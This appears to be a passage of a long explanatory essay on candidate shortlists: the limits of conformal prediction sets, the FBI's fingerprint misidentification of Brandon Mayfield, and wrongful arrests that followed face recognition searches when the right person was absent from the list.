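Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could achieve a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall would achieve this, because even if all the misses (0.5% of the total) fell within one such group, they would amount to at most 5% of it. However, the lists would be much longer than for a 95% target, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better.

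A designer can still give useful guarantees to groups that she names in advance, such as men under 25, by calibrating on each group separately. She needs enough past cases from each group, and more data as the groups become more varied. A patient gets a guarantee for people like her only if someone has already defined that group.

### Equal coverage, unequal help

Calibrating prediction sets separately for each group of people has become a common standard of fairness. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether it leads to fair decisions. They recruited 600 people online for three tasks: naming the occupation of someone in a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a recorded voice. Some participants had no list, while others had lists with a 90% target,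 calibrated either on all groups together or on each group separately. The groups were the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, sorted by age in the first task and by gender in the other two.

The lists helped most where the classifier was already strong. With ordinary lists, participants' odds of a right answer were 34% higher than without a list when the photograph showed a younger person, and 8% higher when it showed an older one. Separate calibration reduced the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but made the help more unequal. The odds were then 37% higher than without a list for photographs of younger people and 9% lower for photographs of older people, although that drop was too small to rule out chance. In all three tasks, separate calibration widened the gap between the groups that the lists helped most and least.

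The researchers argue that some groups are harder to classify, so their lists must be longer to reach the same coverage, and longer lists help people less. They recommend equalizing list length instead of coverage. Their data only partly support this. In the biography task, one version of the lists had nearly the same average length for men and women, yet it produced about as large a gap as separate calibration did.

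Participants in this study could choose answers outside the list. When people must choose from the list, low coverage for older people limits how often anyone can be right about them, so equal coverage may matter more than it did in this study. Nobody has compared the two settings, and a designer who enforces a list should measure both coverage and final accuracy for each group.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

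Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. This assumption fails for a plant app calibrated on summer flowers when users upload bare twigs in winter or take the app abroad on holiday. It also fails for a hospital when a new disease arrives.

The effect can be gradual. In a blog post, Jessica Hullman described an experiment in which people labelled images with the help of lists built for 95% coverage. On images that her group had distorted, coverage fell but stayed above 80%. The classifier's confidence was lower on these images, so the lists grew, from an average of about 11 labels to 17 for the easier images and from 30 to 61 for the harder ones. Some lists had more than 100 labels. People did slightly better with these variable-length lists than with a fixed list of ten. Still, the miss rate had risen from the promised 5% to up to 20%,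 and users could not have known this from the stated guarantee.

The lists grow only if the classifier becomes less sure. If a plant from another continent looks like a local one, the classifier may be confident but wrong, and the list will be short. If the plant isn't in the app's catalogue, its coverage is zero whatever the cut-off.

Statisticians have adapted the method to such changes, but each version needs its own assumption. One approach assumes that only the mix of species changes, for instance that orchids are more common in May but look the same. The designer can then give the old orchid photographs more weight, if she knows or can estimate the new mix. Another assumes that the kinds of photograph change, but that the right answer for any given photograph stays the same.

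A more flexible approach, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, makes no assumption about where cases come from and adjusts the lists as it goes. If the target is to omit the right answer from 5% of lists, the program shortens its lists by one small step after each case in which the right answer was listed, and lengthens them by 19 steps after each omission. The steps balance when one list in 20 omits the right answer. This keeps the omission rate near 5% over a long run, though it may be higher for a while. But somebody has to tell the program after every case whether the right answer was on the list.

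### A record that cannot show omissions

When users must choose from the list, the organisation can't measure true coverage from its own records. If the app stores each user's choice as the right answer, every stored answer is on its list. Recorded coverage, the share of lists that contain the stored answer, is therefore 100% whether true coverage is 95% or 50%.

If the app's designers calibrate on these records, the lists get worse. Every stored answer scored at or below the old cut-off, because it was on the list. The new cut-off is the score that 95% of stored answers fall below, so it can't be higher than the old one and will normally be lower. If people's wrong picks have much the same scores as their right ones, each round keeps 95% of the previous coverage. Coverage falls from 95% to 90.25%, then to 85.7%, and is below 60% by the tenth calibration, while recorded coverage stays at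 100%. The fall is slower if wrong picks tend to score close to the cut-off, but calibrating on these records can't reverse it.

Gibbs and Candès's rule would fail faster. It would never receive a report of an omission, so it would shorten the lists after every case. If the app always offers at least one species, the user would end up confirming the classifier's top guess.

Ding and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which a rare species never appears on the lists, users confirm the suggestions they see, and the app learns even more about the common lookalike. They hope better lists will start the opposite cycle, in which users identify more photographs of rare plants and the classifier learns from those photographs.

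### Letting users answer "none of these"

A "none of these" button helps because it lets users tell the program that the right species is missing from its shortlist, though not which species it is. Statisticians call this semi-bandit feedback. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) develops a method for it. The paper's example is a person searching a large collection for the document that answers her question. She picks the document if the program found it and otherwise reports that the search failed.

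Their program starts by listing every possible answer and shortens the lists only as evidence accumulates, leaving a margin for chance error. When a user reports that the right answer is missing, the program doesn't have that answer's score, so it records the current cut-off instead. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the lists will contain everything the best possible lists would, as long as cases keep coming from the same source.

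In tests over 10,000 rounds with a 90% target, the method kept its coverage on image labelling, document search and a simulated auction. A version of Gibbs and Candès's rule that learned only from cases where the right answer was listed fell short of the target in all three, and so did a simple method with no safety margin.

Because of this caution, an organisation that adopted the method would get no benefit from it at first. With 10,000 rounds, the margin after t cases is the square root of 9.21/t, and the program can't drop any answer until the margin is below the tolerated miss rate. This takes about 920 cases for a 10% miss rate and about 3,700 for 5%. Until then, people must choose from the complete set, which was 1,000 categories in the image task.

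*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a later method that drops the assumption that cases come from the same source. The program tries different cut-offs, learns which do well, and keeps coverage near the target over a long run. Like the method of Ge and colleagues, it must receive a report of each omission.

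Both methods rely on the person to notice that the right answer is missing, and the objection is that she probably won't. If a program adjusts its lists until reported omissions reach its target, but people report only a share r of omissions, the true miss rate is the target divided by r. With a 5% target, the true rate is 10% if people report half the omissions and 25% if they report a fifth. On an enforced list without a "none of these" button, r is zero and nothing limits the true miss rate.

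The researchers' experiments don't test whether people notice when the right answer is missing from the shortlist, because their simulated users always recognised the right answer and always reported its absence. A searcher who knows which document she wants may be nearly as reliable, but an amateur botanist who sees three plausible orchids probably won't be.

### What the defenders can say

A defender of shortlists can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the problems have known remedies. Separate cut-offs protect rare species when there are enough photographs, and adjusted scores help when there aren't. The defender can also argue that shortlists should be compared with what people would do alone. An amateur who has never heard of *Abeliophyllum distichum* would not have named it anyway, so its omission from her list leaves her no worse off. This reply is fair for hobbyists, but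 it doesn't help an ecologist who needs to know where the shrub still grows, and it is weaker for a doctor who might have recognised a rare disease without the list.

More importantly, an audit sample can supply the correct answers. A botanist can identify the plants in some of the photographs herself, and a hospital can check its lists against later biopsies, as long as nobody chooses the cases based on what the lists contain.

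Such checks measure average coverage well but coverage of rare species badly. If a botanist names 400 random photographs, she can estimate an overall coverage of 95% to within about two percentage points. In the earlier example, though, only about 20 of the 400 would show a rare plant, and most rare species wouldn't appear at all. The organisation could instead test the app on photographs of rare plants from a botanical garden, where the species are known for certain. But those photographs may differ from the ones users upload from the field, which brings back the problem of calibration data from a different source.

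The statistical guarantee therefore lets someone control how often a shortlist leaves out the right answer, provided new cases are like the past ones. She can extend that control to any group for which she has enough confirmed cases. But the same 95% is compatible with almost any distribution of omissions, so the guarantee doesn't answer the complaint of a person whose species, disease or age group bears most of them. It also can't reveal an omission afterwards, and when people must choose from the list, it depends on confirmed answers that the system has stopped producing.

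This affects who should answer for the errors. Before releasing a plant app, its designers can count the species that its lists usually omit, as Ding and colleagues did with a public collection of photographs. A user who picks a common lookalike from a list of two does not see that count. If the designers knew that 421 species would usually be missing and kept a single cut-off because overall coverage was 90%, the omissions result from their choice, not hers.

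## Fingerprint candidate lists and the arrest of Brandon Mayfield

Fingerprint examiners also work from shortlists. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) searches a database for the prints most like a mark from a crime scene, and the examiner decides whether any of them came from the same finger. She can reject every candidate, but she can't use the list to identify someone who isn't on it. In 2004 the FBI failed to reject one candidate, the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield, and wrongly linked him to the Madrid train bombings.

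### How the search works

The fullest account of the case is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the Department of Justice's internal watchdog. It describes how the FBI's fingerprint system worked at the time.

1. The examiner marks points on the crime-scene print where a ridge ends or splits in two, and the direction the ridge takes there.
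2. She chooses which databases to search. The program could cover no more than 30% of the main criminal file at once, so she narrowed the search, for instance to one finger or one sex.
3. The program compares the pattern of points with millions of stored prints, scores each one and lists the 10 or 20 with the highest scores.
4. The examiner compares the candidates with the mark by eye, using details that the program ignores, such as the path of a ridge between two points. She decides in each case that the same finger made both prints (an identification), that it did not (an exclusion), or that she can't tell (inconclusive).

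A prediction set grows when the AI is less certain. This list simply takes the highest scorers, so if the person who left the mark isn't in the database, it fills up with other people. Its coverage is

c = e × (1 − m),

where e is the share of marks left by people in the database and m is the share of those people whom the search fails to list. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that the best program in a recent international test missed about 2% of people in searches on index fingers. That test did not use crime-scene marks, which have an evaluation of their own. If 40% of marks came from people in the database, coverage with a 2% miss rate would be 0.40 × 0.98, or about 39%. A longer list could raise that to 40% at most.

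Examiners therefore routinely reject whole lists. The FBI made about 1,200 identifications from such searches in the system's first years, a small fraction of the searches it ran. The person identified had the highest score in more than 80% of the searches that produced an identification. This suggests that the ranking is good, but the figure excludes searches where the system left the right person off the list or the examiner overlooked them.

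### The print on the blue bag

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. The bag had two usable fingerprints on it, and the police sent images of these and other prints abroad through Interpol, the international police organisation.

Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven points on one of the prints from the bag and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates, listed without names. The fourth was the left index finger of Mayfield, whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager in 1985 on a charge that a court later dismissed. Green concluded that the fourth candidate had left the print and, following the unit's practice, did not compare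 the remaining candidates.

The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who was not in the FBI's database, so every candidate was wrong. Naming Mayfield was an out-of-list error, but Green could have avoided it by rejecting all 20 candidates. He found no match for any of the other prints from Madrid, including the second print from the bag, which the Spanish police later matched to Daoud's thumb.

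A close lookalike misled Green. Ten of the points he used to identify Mayfield also matched Daoud's print, and other FBI examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. The Inspector General found no earlier report of so much agreement between prints from two people. The size of the database made such a coincidence more likely, because a search through millions of prints picks out the ones most easily confused with the mark. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* makes the same point, and adds that a larger database is more likely to contain the right person. Adding records, like lengthening the shortlist, can therefore raise coverage but make the examiner's choice harder.

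Ken Smith, an examiner who had spent 14 years on a professional board that investigated wrong identifications, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them and that all but one came from computer searches. This is one man's recollection, and it can't be turned into an error rate because he didn't say how many correct identifications came from such searches.

### Why review inside the FBI failed

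After seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed the type or position of five of the seven points he had marked for the search. Four of those five had matched Daoud's print as he first marked them. He also charted five features that have no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, in which the examiner finds details in a blurred mark because the candidate's clear print suggests them.

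The upper left part of the mark did not match Mayfield's fingerprint at all. Under the FBI's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out an identification. Green attributed the difference to a separate touch by another finger or another person. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, accepted this explanation but later said that the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go".

John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the identification knowing that Green had already made it. Another unit chief checked only the report's form and contents. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One thought the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other did not believe that a separate touch explained the differences, but at most mentioned his concerns in passing. The laboratory did not require examiners to record which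 features they relied on or how they explained differences, so a later reviewer had little to check.

On 13 April, the Spanish police laboratory reported that its comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Two days later, before learning why, the FBI laboratory told colleagues that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints and reached the same conclusion. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have found out why the Spanish disagreed and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

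The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified him. By April they knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. One of them admitted that they might have been more sceptical of a match with somebody else. The Inspector General concluded that these facts probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the match, but that the main causes were the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence.

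Field agents found nothing linking Mayfield to the bombings and no record of travel to Spain. They considered that he might have used an alias, or touched the bag in the United States before somebody took it to Spain, rather than doubting the fingerprint.

### How the error came to light

On 21 April, Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the match. Wieners and one FBI colleague left expecting the Spanish to agree, but the FBI's representative in Madrid later said he had not been confident either way. Spanish officials say they promised only to look again. Three Spanish teams re-examined the print and found differences from Mayfield's fingerprint that they could not reconcile. The head of the Spanish laboratory says he told the FBI this on 11 or 12 May, but the representative denies hearing it before 19 May.

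By then Mayfield was in jail. The FBI had arrested him on 6 May, after journalists began asking about an American suspect, and was holding him as a material witness, a person whose testimony the authorities need. The court appointed an independent examiner, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had chosen, and on 19 May he testified that the print was Mayfield's.

The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the mark was Daoud's. In April, suspects had blown themselves up during a police raid on a flat near Madrid, and officers had found documents bearing Daoud's name in the debris. Spain had his fingerprints on file from an immigration case. His right middle finger matched the mark, including the upper left part that the FBI had attributed to a separate touch.

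The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, although the prosecutor still maintained that the print was his. Even when they had Daoud's prints, some FBI examiners favoured Mayfield, others favoured Daoud, and others thought both men had touched the same spot. On 24 May, the FBI withdrew the identification, declared the print useless for comparison and apologised. It did not formally name Daoud until July.

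The Spanish police exposed the error, and evidence from their own investigation was decisive. Their laboratory had rejected the match five weeks before Mayfield's release, but that alone did not persuade the FBI. The police could also name another suspect, one whom the FBI's search could not return. Without the documents from the flat, the two laboratories might have continued to disagree, with a court-appointed expert supporting the FBI.

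The FBI laboratory blamed "practitioner error". Green signed a memorandum, as instructed, saying that he should have judged the print unfit for comparison from the start. The Inspector General rejected this explanation because examiners later identified Daoud from the same print. Green was responsible for a poor comparison, but the laboratory had also chosen to use a verifier who knew the first examiner's conclusion and to keep almost no record of how examiners reached their conclusions.

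### Planting the right print in the list

The right print was missing from the list in Mayfield's case, but a list can also mislead an examiner when the right print is on it. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the candidates matters. They sent lists to 23 qualified examiners as part of their normal casework, and the examiners did not know they were in a study. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, half with 10 candidates and half with 20, and had to compare every candidate, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons.

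About half of the lists (1,832) contained the true match. The researchers placed the match first, near the top (second of 10 or third of 20), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. The table shows how often examiners failed to identify it, either excluding it or calling it inconclusive.

| Place of the true match | Excluded, 10-item list | Inconclusive, 10-item list | Excluded, 20-item list | Inconclusive, 20-item list | Missed, all lists |
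|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.3% | 10.5% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 17.1% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 15.8% | 14.5% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 31.3% |
| Last | 13.8% | 9.9% | 16.5% | 12.5% | 26.3% |

Overall, examiners missed 27.4% of the matches they were shown. The differences between positions were small enough to be chance, and examiners found the match as often in last place as in first. But they spent longest on the true match when it came first, and those who compared quickly were more likely to miss it when it was lower on the list. Quick comparisons were also associated with more misses in general. Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, found the same link when they tracked the eyes of 121 examiners. Neither study shows that more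 time would have prevented the misses, because examiners may give up sooner on prints in which they see little.

Examiners made only 49 wrong identifications in 55,200 comparisons, and these clustered in the first two places on the list. Four were on 20-item lists that included the true match, all in the first two places and all above the true match. This pattern suggests that people trust the top of the list, but it rests on very few cases. Dror and Wertheim also removed lists on which an examiner had identified more than one print, as possible slips. That left 12 wrong identifications, none of them among those four. In each of the four, then, the examiner had also identified another print on the list, possibly the right one.

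Similarity might explain the clustering, since the program puts the candidates it finds most similar to the mark at the top. The researchers reply that similarity alone would produce wrong identifications only on lists without the true match. This doesn't follow, because an examiner who overlooks the true match can still wrongly identify a similar print.

### When the right print is missing

The researchers ran two more experiments of about the same size, in which they also altered the scores and order of candidates. Examiners made 37 wrong identifications on about 4,300 lists that lacked the true match (0.9%) and 16 on about 3,060 that included it (0.5%). They named nobody on at least 99% of the lists that lacked it. Trained people who expect most searches to fail can evidently reject a whole list.

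That rate may not hold in a search like the one that listed Mayfield. The candidates came from a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints, which held far fewer potential lookalikes than the FBI's database of 47 million people. For this reason, Dror and Wertheim warn against reading their figures as error rates. The experiments also could not measure how often real systems omit the right person, because the researchers decided which lists would include the match.

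The experiments also can't show whether examiners knew that the right print was missing. An examiner who rejects all 20 candidates records the same result whether the match is missing or she overlooked it. In the first experiment, examiners didn't identify the true match in 502 searches where it was on the list and roughly 1,850 where it wasn't. About one in five of these failed searches therefore had the match on the list. The share would be lower in ordinary work, where fewer lists contain the match. If one list in ten did and examiners still missed 27.4% of matches, the share would be about 3%.

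Examiners seem to prefer missing a match to naming the wrong person. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a test with known answers in which 226 examiners compared palm marks. They wrongly identified 0.7% of the pairs that did not match and wrongly excluded 9.5% of those that did. Caution protects people like Mayfield, but it leaves more guilty people unidentified, and a laboratory that checks only identifications will not discover those misses.

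### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to shuffle the candidates so that examiners can't tell which one the program ranked first. In the second experiment, examiners given shuffled lists missed more true matches than those given lists in the program's order, and they made more wrong identifications on 10-item lists. In the third experiment, shuffling made no clear difference to misses. These tests don't settle whether shuffling helps, because nobody told the examiners that the order was random, as a laboratory adopting the practice presumably would. Dror and Wertheim doubt that shuffling is warranted until researchers have weighed the bias it removes against the useful information it discards.

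The case for hiding the program's scores is even weaker. Spreading the scores further apart had no clear overall effect on misses in either experiment, although examiners in the third experiment spent longer on candidates with higher scores. It is not clear that either remedy would have helped Mayfield. He was fourth on the list, and Daoud was not on it, so reordering the list could not have led examiners to Daoud.

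A stricter standard for prints found by computer search would address the lookalikes more directly. An examiner comparing the best matches from millions of people should expect some striking similarities by chance. Dror and Wertheim looked at professional guidelines and dozens of laboratories and found no apparent advice on how examiners should adjust their threshold.

The Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see in the mark before they look at any candidate. The Mayfield case supports this. Green marked seven points for the search, before he had seen any candidate, and later changed five of them. A reviewer who compared the two versions in March 2004 could have asked him why he made those changes.

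The Inspector General and an international panel that the FBI convened also recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can infer that conclusion, so the laboratory also has to send comparisons that ended in exclusion or doubt. Doing so would also catch some of the missed matches that nobody otherwise checks. *Digital capture of fingerprints in a disaster victim identification setting*, which describes how the Dutch police identified the victims of flight MH17, notes that their fingerprint system includes a double-blind procedure for comparison and verification.

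It is uncertain whether blind verification would have saved Mayfield. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that knowing the first result had biased Massey, partly because Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, reached the same conclusion. But Moses also knew that the FBI had made an identification. His agreement shows that an outsider could make the same mistake, but not what an examiner would have concluded without knowing the FBI's answer. A blind verifier would have had the same ten similar points to consider, and the same mismatch in the upper left.

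A blind verifier who rejected Mayfield would have kept an innocent man out of jail, but she could not have found Daoud on the same list. Her rejection would have left the print unidentified, giving investigators a reason to keep looking and to compare it with new suspects. Once the FBI accepted Mayfield as the match, its agents instead spent their time trying to explain how his finger could have touched the bag.

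## Face recognition lists when the right person is missing

Police also search databases for faces. A detective submits a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera still, and a program returns the stored photographs that look most like it. As with fingerprints, she can reject every candidate but can't use the list to identify somebody who isn't on it. The fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's later experiments picked nobody from at least 99% of the lists that lacked the true match. People reviewing faces have done far worse in experiments, and police in the United States have jailed more than a dozen innocent people after accepting a look-alike.

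### Why a failed search still returns faces

The program gives each stored photograph a similarity score, which measures how much it resembles the submitted picture, not how likely it is to show the same person. The difference came up in a lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, over an arrest that followed a casino's face recognition alert. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a former guard at the casino described up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing alike.

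A face recognition program returns only photographs that score at or above a threshold, so the threshold determines whether a search can come back empty. NIST (2021), the US standards agency that tests these programs, calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". It measures two error rates, using N for the number of people in the database, R for the number of candidates examined and T for the threshold.

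- The false negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them.
- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway.

At a threshold of zero, the false positive rate is 100% by definition. As in a fingerprint search, the list fills with look-alikes if the person sought is not in the database.

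### Eight passport photographs

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people review such lists. They copied a check that the Australian Passport Office uses to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. A commercial program compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and picked the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring candidate with an earlier passport photograph of the applicant. The other half showed eight strangers. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the photographs matched.

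In the first experiment, 36 students each saw 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults in their forties, 41.1% for teenagers and young adults, and 39.0% for children. The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff and set a limit of 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Right answers, all lists |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
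| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

On a list without the applicant, the only possible mistake is to pick a stranger. White and colleagues describe the error rates on these lists as comparable to those on lists with the applicant, so students and review staff must have picked a stranger on roughly half of them. They report that examiners made "25% less errors" there, which must mean 25 percentage points. Examiners also found the applicant 18 points more often when the photograph was on the list, and the average of 25 and 18 is the 21.5-point gap in overall accuracy between examiners and students. Examiners therefore picked a stranger on about a quarter of the lists without the applicant.

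The examiners did better because they were better at rejecting wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they missed the right photograph as often as anyone else, but they chose a wrong one much less often. Experience alone did not produce this skill. Review staff, who checked about 60 lists a day in their normal work, did no better than students, and accuracy was unrelated to years of service. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

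White and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on the program's choice of candidates. A search through millions of photographs, like one through millions of fingerprints, finds closer look-alikes than researchers find when they put line-ups together by hand. In an earlier experiment with hand-made line-ups of ten faces, people made about 30% errors. The long gap between passport photographs can't explain the errors on lists without the applicant, since those lists contained no older photograph of the applicant. Participants also did slightly worse with white applicants than with others (48.1% against 52.3%). The researchers suggest that the program may have found closer look-alikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white.

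These error rates would not carry over directly to a passport office. By one estimate, about one application in 400 is fraudulent. If staff picked a stranger from half of all honest applicants' lists, they would accuse about 200 honest people for every fraudulent application, so staff at work presumably reject far more lists than they did in the experiment. That probably makes them miss more frauds, because people tend to overlook what they rarely see. A detective with an unsolved crime and a list of suspects may feel the opposite pressure, to pick somebody.

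### Guessing after a failed search

A longer list gives the right person more chances to appear, but it can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested lists of different lengths on inexperienced reviewers and then on experienced ones. In both groups, lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications than shorter lists. Reviewers also took longer and were less confident.

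The response times suggest why. Reviewers who answered accurately usually answered quickly. When reviewers searched the list and failed to find a match, they guessed, often wrongly. If the right person is not on the list, every search fails, so a reviewer who works this way will end up guessing unless she is willing to reject all the faces.

When the right person is missing from the list, no face stands out. That should warn the reviewer, but many people choose the closest face anyway, so a human can't be relied on to notice the omission. A police department could record how long each decision takes and be more skeptical of slow identifications. It would need to test this on its own staff first, because fingerprint examiners showed a different pattern, with more missed matches in quick comparisons.

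### Arrests that followed a face search

The available counts of wrongful arrests come from advocates and researchers, and they differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026. A month later, Yu and Wessler named 14 people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of those arrested. The latest figure, at least 16, comes from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in September 2026 in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

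These are all minimum figures, because a case is counted only if the person can show that the police were wrong and the use of face recognition becomes known. They are also hard to turn into a rate, though Detroit is a partial exception. Its police ran 100 face searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and one led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was innocent and eight months pregnant.

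In spring 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran a photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. The Fargo police sought charges against Lipps. Her lawsuit says the West Fargo police saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

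According to the complaint, the Fargo detective did not check Lipps's travel or financial records and ignored her neck tattoo, which the woman in the bank's footage did not have. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds the complaint's claim that no bank witness had identified her. US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 December, but by then she had lost her home and car.

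Fargo's former police chief later admitted a basic mistake, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian report of an ABC News story. Officers had believed that the program also analysed the banks' security footage, but it had searched only for the face in the photograph on the fake card. That photograph may not have shown the thief, in which case even a perfect program with a complete database would have returned somebody else.

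The search in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case used a better picture. In August 2024, a man showed a false Texas driving licence and tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, where cameras recorded his face unobstructed. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that a face search returned a police booking photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name, and that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, concluded that both showed Osorio. In the images filed with the court, Osorio resembled the suspect only in being a Black man with facial hair. His head shape, features, haircut and complexion were different.

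Kilmer swore in his complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio proved he was at work in Nebraska when the man tried to cash the cheque.

Both errors came to light through records of where the accused person had been, which the police could have looked for before the arrest. Someone who was paid in cash or was home alone might have had no such records. The published accounts don't establish whether the real culprit was in the database in either case. Kilmer made an in-list error if the culprit's photograph was further down the results and an out-of-list error if it was missing, but rejecting Osorio would have been right either way.

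In the Reno case, a casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that an accomplice at the licensing department might have supplied it. FBI agents similarly explained away the evidence in Brandon Mayfield's favour. A detective, Monique Sheahan, later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion.

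### When a second opinion repeats the resemblance

Police usually say that they treat a face match only as a lead and look for other evidence. Often they show a witness the candidate's photograph among photographs of other people, known as fillers. But the program selected the candidate from millions because he looks like the suspect, and the fillers may look much less like him. A witness who honestly picks the closest face will then pick the program's candidate. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that such follow-up steps make the original error worse.

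In Robert Dillon's case in Florida, two witnesses picked his photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Police had a face match and two identifications, but all three depended on how he looked. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists evidence that did not depend on his appearance. A licence plate database indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was said to be a "regular" at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, too far away to be one. The complaint alleges that the officer knew these facts and left them out of the warrant application.

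Police may also never see the shortlist. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a suspect to a national mailing list. An unidentified recipient ran a face search and sent back one name and one photograph. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified Williams, but told police in two other counties only that somebody had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photographs and thought they looked alike. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

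Judges who approve warrants may know even less. In an Ohio murder case, police testified that a search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people". According to the ACLU of Ohio, they focused on one person, Mr Tolbert, and did not tell the judge who approved a search of his home that they had used face recognition. The trial judge excluded the evidence from that search, but an appeals court reversed the order in September 2025. The case shows that the person approving a decision may not know that a list existed, and so can't ask who else was on it or whether the right person might be missing. It doesn't show that police had the wrong man.

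### Rules that treat a match as a lead

Federal guidance from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security tells police to use face search results only as a lead, not as the sole basis for identifying or arresting somebody. It also asks them to review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one. That review can catch an error when the right person is lower on the list, but if the right person is missing, it gives the reviewer more look-alikes to consider.

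Detroit went further in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face search lead and a photo line-up. Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), in effect since July 2025, bars police who have used a face search to identify a suspect from holding a line-up unless they have other evidence against that person. This protects the witness's memory as well as the suspect, because a witness who picks a look-alike may later remember his face as the culprit's. But the section governs line-ups, so it would not have stopped the Maryland detectives who compared two photographs themselves.

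Both rules help when the right person is absent, because they make police look for evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance. The Florence police department's policy already said that a face match could not establish grounds for arrest without further investigation, but Kilmer is accused of arresting Osorio without doing any.

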